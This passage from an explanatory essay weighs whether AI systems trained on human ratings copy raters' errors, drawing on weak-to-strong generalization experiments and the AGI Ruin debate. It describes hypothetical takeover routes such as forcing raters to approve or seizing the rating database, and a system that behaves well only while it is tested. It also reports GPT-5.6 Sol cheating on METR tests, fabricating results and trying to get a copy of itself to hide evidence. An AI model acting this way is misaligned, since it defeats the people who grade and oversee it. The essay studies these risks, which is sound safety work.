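2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and a model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half the gap, and one that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

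| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
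| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, but results were poor in reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The extra training on the text of the responses added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered. That share reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking the correct labels.

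The reward-modelling data came from ChatGPT, and the "correct" labels were human labelers' choices. This experiment therefore tested whether a large model could recover people's rating rule from a small model's poor imitation of it. It provides no evidence about whether a reward model can avoid learning people's own mistakes. The language questions are more useful here, because their answers don't depend on which response a rater preferred.

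Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, ordinary training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap, but they trained their students briefly on limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once, apparently because it learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have increased the share of the gap recovered, compared with training to the end, by 15 percentage points for the language questions and about five for reward modelling.

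*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this advice with theory. It derives upper and lower bounds on a student's errors and concludes that the supervisor needs to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train too long on the supervisor's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If the student copied its supervisor exactly, the two wouldn't disagree, so the guaranteed improvement would be zero.

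### How many mistakes did the students copy?

Wentworth and Turner disagree about the same study. Wentworth made a rough estimate from its charts for the language questions:

| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | How often the student agrees | Student's errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By this estimate, the student is wrong on 34% of the questions. Wentworth attributed 28 of those percentage points to copying the supervisor and concluded that copied errors were already the main limit on the student's performance, though he said he hadn't put much care into the analysis. The study gives these values only in charts, and his 70% is a middle figure for agreement, which varies greatly with the student's size.

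Another commenter objected that the student would have got some of those questions wrong even with perfect labels. Hard questions are hard for both models, and models of similar size make similar predictions anyway. The objection is stronger because Burns and colleagues converted every dataset to questions with two possible answers, so if the supervisor and the student are both wrong, they must agree. The 28% therefore includes every mistake the student made on those questions, whatever the cause.

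The gap recovered, meaning how far the student moves from its supervisor's accuracy toward the accuracy it would reach with correct labels, gives a better estimate of how much the flawed labels reduced accuracy. Wentworth's student is right 66% of the time, six points more than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues report that the largest students recovered about 25% of the gap with the smallest supervisors. If Wentworth's student also recovered 25%, correct labels would have produced 84% accuracy, and the flawed labels reduced accuracy by 18 points. If it recovered 50%, correct labels would have produced 72%, and the reduction was only six points. Copying could therefore explain most of the student's errors or less than a fifth of them, depending on which pair of models Wentworth's figures describe.

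Separate evidence suggests that the larger figure is closer to the truth for very unequal pairs. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example above, accuracy would rise from 66% to about 79%. Because the labels were the same, the student must already have been able to answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong. The added term reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

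Turner replied that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found this for language questions, chess and reward modelling, and it surprised them because the larger students had more capacity to imitate and trained on the same labels. But the commenter's objection applies here too. A more capable student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it would agree with fewer of the supervisor's wrong answers even if its tendency to copy stayed the same.

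Turner also said that stronger students keep improving when the supervisor stays the same size. This fairly describes the results on the language questions but not on chess, where larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap and their accuracy levelled off or possibly declined. Overall, he thought the results showed that flawed labels aren't an obvious cause of disaster, but he accepted that they can make some things meaningfully worse.

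### Mistakes that are easy to predict

In one experiment in the study's appendix, the student could easily predict its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers trained both as simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features in this representation, while the student had all of them, so the student could imitate the supervisor perfectly. The student was little more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

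They then combined the two, adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the errors. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Similarly, if a contractor is sometimes careless and always overrates confident answers, a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to overrate confidence but would not learn the careless mistakes.

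Another experiment trained language models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions. The models learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes. Their accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

In the most extreme test, the researchers revealed the supervisor's label in every question by adding a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The model could then copy the supervisor without knowing anything about the subject. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding confidence, which had recovered about 80% on the original questions, now recovered 4.6%, with results varying widely between tasks.

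Human raters' mistakes could be closer to this extreme than a small model's mistakes are. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains people's misconceptions and tastes, but they aren't trained specifically to imitate small language models. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

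They also urge caution because pretraining had probably exposed the students to questions much like the test questions. To check whether this explained the results, they used an older image-recognition network, with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise newer networks that had learned from images without any labels. The better of two students reached 64.2%, which closed 41.5% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the 74.9% it reached when trained on correct labels. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor without having seen the task in pretraining. The researchers didn't train any policy against their reward models, so they couldn't tell whether the students' improvements would persist under optimisation.

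A more direct test would use human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label data for the strongest available models, then comparing the results with those from small-model supervisors. Adults could check the students' answers.

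## Why might an exact copy of the rater's function be dangerous in a highly capable system?

An exact copy of the rating rule would include the raters' mistakes. The best-known argument that this could be deadly is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of "lethalities" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), written by its co-founder Yudkowsky. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

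Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn the errors too. He claims that a system able to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators" would kill those operators. The referent is the process that really produces the rewards, which can differ from whatever the operators hoped to reward. His argument has four premises:

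1. Ratings contain systematic errors.
2. A learner that predicts ratings accurately reproduces those errors.
3. The trained system optimises strongly for high ratings.
4. At a high level of capability, some of the system's options combine top ratings with terrible outcomes.

Item 20 concerns only what would follow if a system pursued high ratings. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky doubts that training would give a system that goal. He would accept a system powerful enough for some enormous engineering task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't claim that the problem would be impossible to solve with a century and unlimited retries, but he expects disaster because the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system would leave nobody alive to try again.

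### Everyday mistakes

Ratings contain systematic errors, such as a preference for a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) finds that the assertiveness of model-written outputs also skewed how many factual errors people reported in them. The paper gives preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs disproportionately more assertive, as one would expect if the policy learns the raters' error.

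In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth gives everyday examples from memory, some of them from a textbook on the psychology of happiness. People underestimate how much a long commute will affect them and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. At a theme park, queues take up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memory of the day. Suppose he values an hour of rides at 10 points and an hour of queueing at −2. His average hour at the park is then worth −1.4 points, but he remembers the day as if it had averaged 6.4. A system that planned his days to earn high ratings afterwards would choose the park over a quiet day worth 3 points an hour. Someone who cares more about memories than about the hours they spend might agree with that choice.

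Wentworth doesn't think errors like these would kill anyone. He expects mild optimisation for such ratings to produce something like *The Good Place*, a television comedy set in an afterlife that looks like paradise but makes its residents miserable.

A commenter on the dialogue gives a higher-stakes example. If asked how much we should spend to save one child from leukaemia, the commenter expects, most people would say there is no limit. No hospital operates that way, and a system that took the answer literally could spend an entire health budget on the first patient.

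An exact copy would reproduce the rater's errors, but real reward models are less exact. Student models in the weak-to-strong experiments avoided some of their supervisors' errors, while other networks have errors that their raters may not share. Fein and colleagues, for instance, found reward models with biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular language models. An imperfect copy could therefore be either safer or more dangerous than an exact one.

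### Why would a small bias cost more than a little value?

Tyre began the dialogue by asking why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be lethal. He reasoned that we would lose some value where it is wrong. Wentworth replied that calling the errors a bias makes them sound small, and that in many situations ratings are spectacularly far from what people want.

The earlier proof about approximate reward models also applies to the ratings themselves. If the rater's scores are never more than e points from the intended criterion, a system that maximises them loses at most 2e by that criterion, so Tyre is right when e is small. Item 20 therefore holds only if the system can reach at least one option that raters would score far too highly.

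Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect such options. He imagines a system that writes one sentence at a time and a person who rates each sentence from 1 to 100. He assumes that the system tries only to maximize the current rating and can't seize the rating controls. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved alongside other people's attempts at persuasion, so he thinks it can withstand roughly as much pressure as those attempts apply. But the system is useful only if it finds sentences that people rate more highly than anything a person would write, so it has to search harder than people do. If it searches hard enough, he expects it to find sentences that defeat the rater's judgement in ways nobody could foresee.

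Heavy optimisation finds the rare answers that a reward model overrates, and it could also find rare false arguments that the raters themselves would give the highest rating. Nobody knows how rare such arguments are or how quickly a search would reach them, so this premise rests on an analogy with human persuasion, not on measurement.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's example objected that developers may not need so much optimisation, since many copies of a roughly human-level system could already do a great deal and raters might still be able to judge them reliably. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky replies to proposals of this kind that one developer's restraint doesn't prevent others from building a stronger system. The danger therefore depends on what the whole industry does as well as on the rating rule.

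### Frozen copies and live ratings

A terrible outcome could earn a top rating in different ways, depending on what the system is trying to maximise. A frozen copy gives every input the score the raters would have given it when the copy was made. Threatening the actual raters therefore doesn't change its scores, but any input that would have misled, bribed or frightened them into giving a high rating still gets one.

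When people are still giving the ratings, a system can raise them by misleading the raters, or by controlling the raters or the record of their choices. Yudkowsky argues in item 18 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that a reward signal can't be a reliable sign of good behaviour if deceiving or replacing the people behind it also produces a high reward.

Wentworth gives three examples of goals a system might have learned by the end of training, and what it might do with much more power.

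| What the system tries to maximise | How it could get the top score |
|---|---|
| Approval from a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world | Arrange whatever the cameras will capture, and do anything at all with everything else |
| Approval from the actual raters | Lock them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button |
| Thumbs-up entries in the rating database | Take over the software and fill the database |

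The hypothetical person in the first row is a frozen copy, because that approval doesn't require a living person. The other two rows involve live ratings.

The danger also depends on what a frozen copy takes as input. If it scores only the text of a reply, a system that maximizes nothing but that score needs to write a high-scoring reply and gains nothing by controlling the rest of the world. Any harm comes through people who believe the text, such as the man who takes ibuprofen on its advice. If the copy scores camera images of future events, the system can raise its score by controlling those events, and people who might interfere become an obstacle. Yudkowsky argues in item 19 that nobody knows a rule for judging webcam images that would guarantee the safety of everyone outside the picture.

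Tyre briefly hoped to avoid the problem by using a fixed set of ratings, in which people judged descriptions of events from news reports or fiction instead of the policy's own outputs. He reasoned that when raters judge a policy's outputs, training discourages the misrepresentations they catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation can develop into skilled deception. He then realized that a policy would exploit a reward model trained on the fixed ratings just as it would have exploited the people. His concern about rating a policy's outputs also complicates the case for collecting new labels during training, since they give the policy more chances to learn what the raters miss.

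### Would the system pursue ratings at all?

The mechanical suits appear in the story only if training produces a system whose goal is high ratings. Tyre wondered whether training might produce a system with the right goal instead. Suppose developers gave a very capable AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, from picnics to hard work on a project. The system wouldn't learn his exact concept of happiness, which is vague anyway, but so many examples might settle every question that matters. He wouldn't mind if it turned people into computer emulations, as long as they were enjoying themselves, but he would be horrified if it made unconscious replicas that only acted out having fun.

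Wentworth agreed that an AI would probably form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labelled examples. He thought things might turn out all right if developers could make it pursue that concept. He added that Yudkowsky would expect the AI's concepts to be alien too. But a system can understand happiness and still pursue something else. Training rewards high ratings, so whenever the highest-rated action isn't the one that makes people happiest, a system that pursues ratings earns more reward than one that pursues happiness.

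The advantage could be slight. Suppose the two goals lead to the same action in 49 of 50 training episodes, and in the other episode a rater's mistake gives the system that pursues ratings one extra point. That system earns an average of 0.02 points more per episode. If training chose between the two systems by reward, it would keep the one that pursues ratings.

Turner objects to this picture of training as a choice between goals. In his view, a reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. It doesn't follow that the network adopts the reward as a goal, or even represents it. He compares two imaginary children, one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and one who wants to work hard. The first has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The second leaves a conversation about *Fortnite* because he expects it to distract him in class.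 He makes plans and judges them, but has no interest in finding one that would fool his own judgement.

Turner still accepts much of item 20. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a comparably intelligent system searching for the grader's mistakes. He concludes that developers should avoid building systems that aim at evaluations, and he thinks training can produce systems that don't.

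Yudkowsky also denies that a system would come to pursue exactly what its training rewards. His example in MIRI's list is human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who use contraception. This makes him pessimistic, because a goal that differs from the ratings could just as easily differ from what the developers intended. His argument and Turner's both weaken the third premise, but only Turner's gives a reason for optimism.

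One commenter on the dialogue found Turner's argument convincing for chatbots, which learn by imitating text and then receive feedback on individual responses, but not for systems that gather large amounts of new information and act on it. The type of system affects how much harm a copied error can do. A chatbot that has only learned a habit of flattery will flatter people in new situations, but it won't take over a database to get more approval unless something in it represents approval as a goal.

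### Would training against harm leave a lasting aversion?

Tyre doubted that a trained system would lock people into suits, because developers would heavily penalise anything like that in a simulated test. He suggested that penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people would teach a general aversion to violating their bodies. The lesson has to be fairly general, because a system that had learned only to avoid stabbing people with pine-handled knives might treat a birch-handled one as a loophole. But if the system generalises far enough to work out that every penalty comes from the raters, it may end up caring only about the ratings.

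Wentworth answered with the example of a system that has an accurate model of its own training, including the simulations. When it gets the chance to put simulated people into suits, it predicts that the real people watching will give it a bad rating, so it refrains. Training reinforces this reasoning. After deployment, it gets the chance to put the real raters into suits, predicts excellent ratings, and goes ahead. The system applies the same reasoning in both cases and never has to lie or plan beyond the current episode.

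The example shows that a system's good behaviour in simulations could come from either an aversion to harm or a desire for ratings. It doesn't show that training would remove the aversion. Both motives earn the same reward in those simulations, so training favours neither. The aversion reduces the system's reward only if raters sometimes prefer the harmful option. That could happen often with subtle harms such as bad medical advice, but raters seldom approve of violence.

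Tyre gave two reasons to think the aversion to hurting people would survive. First, a network would probably learn that hurting people is bad long before it could model the rating process in detail. Second, once it understood its situation, it would have a reason to protect the values it already had, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. It might then act as the raters wanted during training to keep its dislike of hurting people, a scenario Tyre admitted was bizarre.

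Wentworth replied that an aversion learned this way resembles an instinct. He thinks general intelligence depends mostly on using a model of the world to search for plans that serve a goal. In his view, people rely on both instinct and search because they are barely intelligent enough to have taken over the planet. An AI that remains in training long after reaching that level may have few instincts left. But if an AI first reaches that level after deployment, perhaps because someone finds a better way to prompt it, he expects it to mix instinct and search more as people do.

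Tyre tentatively accepted this, though he would have been more confident before GPT-4, which seemed to him fairly general and more like a pile of overlapping habits than a planner. He also pointed out that evolution gave people a desire for status that still works in careers unlike anything our ancestors knew, so a learned motive can survive a drastic change in circumstances. He conceded that he might have picked status because it happened to work.

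### Can developers correct failures as they appear?

In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimistic Simplicia points out that training can already hit very precise targets, such as fluent English. When it misses, she thinks the cause is usually clear afterwards. For example, one policy learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game level because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The pessimistic Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, since with a sufficiently powerful system she would have to predict such failures beforehand. He also compares good behaviour in tests to a con man repaying five dollars so that someone will lend him more.

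In a later exchange of comments, Davis took Simplicia's side and Wentworth took Doomimir's. Simplicia's case was that a language model gets most of its abilities from human writing, and RLHF changes it only a little. GPT-4 could describe a plan to threaten or bribe its raters, but it didn't carry one out. One reason is the KL penalty, because a threat would be very unlike the starting model's usual responses.

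Wentworth argued that threats and empty promises don't work. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a clenched fist. Only two people succeeded. One paid his partner a dollar, and the other, Wentworth, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He expects a system trained on ratings to rely on similar tricks.

The KL penalty does little to prevent tricks that the starting model already uses often. If the starting model threatens a rater once in a billion responses, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of about 21. If the starting model bluffs confidently in one response out of five, a policy that always bluffed would have a divergence of only 1.6. So Simplicia may be right about threats without being right about rating errors in general.

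She hoped more broadly that researchers could study these systems and correct them while mistakes are still survivable. Wentworth replied that rating errors tend to hide the failures they cause. A model may repeat a falsehood that both its raters and its developers believe, or invent citations because nobody has time to check them. It may recommend something that works well now and does great damage decades later, as leaded petrol did. In each case the ratings stay high, so nobody knows there is anything to correct. Even the experiment in which people's preference for summaries rose and then fell can't reveal such errors, because it used people's ratings to measure quality.

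Past corrections support both sides. Developers fixed the robot hand's fake grasp and withdrew the GPT-4o update, but in both cases someone could see the behaviour was wrong. A developer who has corrected ten visible failures can't tell from this record whether ten or a thousand more are still hidden. Developers can find some hidden failures by checking answers against something better than the original ratings, such as a pharmacist's opinion or the patient's later health. For advice with effects decades away, no such check exists yet.

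Wentworth acknowledged that pessimists have seldom explained how hidden errors would lead to extinction. He suggested that systems with uncorrected flaws might become the basis for much more capable ones, or supply the feedback that trains them. Each generation could then inherit errors that no person had noticed. This is possible, but it depends on further assumptions about how developers will build and check later systems.

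In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a later dialogue, Simplicia asks why steady progress at making machines behave like humans doesn't count as progress on making AGI safe. A commenter objected that she doesn't seem to know what argument connects that progress to a lower risk. The connection would be reasonably strong if more capable systems failed in similar ways to current ones and their failures remained visible. Yudkowsky expects some dangerous behaviour to appear only when a system could overpower its operators, which would make earlier successes a poor guide.

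### What would fully informed raters change?

Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Their ratings would then always match what they were supposed to measure, and a system that pursued ratings would gain no advantage during training.

Wentworth answered that error-free ratings would remove the pressure towards the wrong goal but wouldn't guarantee the right one. A system that wanted happy people and one that wanted ratings indicating happy people would fit those ratings equally well, but they could act differently after training.

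Knowledge also doesn't protect raters from force. Yudkowsky describes human operators as breakable and manipulable as well as fallible, and even a rater who knows everything will press the thumbs-up button if a mechanical suit moves their hand. Freezing a copy of such a rater would prevent this, but the copy would need the rater's information as well as the rater's standards. A copy that received only camera images would miss whatever happened out of view.

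Since nobody is omniscient, Tyre proposed a weaker condition, that the raters know everything the AI knows. A complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge might achieve this. Wentworth thought meeting this condition might be enough to make ratings non-lethal, depending on what the AI thought about. Training could discourage the AI from considering consequences that people would dislike, and raters would then find no sign of those consequences in its thoughts. He also thought developers with that much insight into a network should set its goal directly instead of relying on ratings.

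### Do current systems go after their graders?

Some recent systems exploit the process that grades them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted the model as cheating when it improved its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

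METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

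| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The table illustrates the difference between a score and the ability it is meant to measure, but METR could draw that distinction only because it had found the cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

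In August, METR and the research group Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident had spent days trying to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Both findings are evidence that capable systems sometimes target the grader instead of the task. Neither tests a learned reward model, because the systems exploited the scoring of technical tests, whereas item 20 is about a function learned from people's judgements. A system can also break into a test without wanting high scores for their own sake. It may have learned in earlier training that any method of passing is acceptable, which would be a habit of the kind Turner describes. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. According to The Decoder's *After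 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

Researchers deliberately built the nearest example involving learned reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version of a language model that exploits the systematic errors of reward models and conceals this. Four teams had investigated the original earlier that year to test methods for discovering hidden objectives. The model shows that a network can pursue a reward model's mistakes as a goal. Because researchers trained it to do this, it provides no estimate of how often ordinary RLHF would produce the same behavior.

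METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. (OpenAI reviewed the evaluation before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether a better-behaved successor had really improved, which the usual tests before release don't provide.
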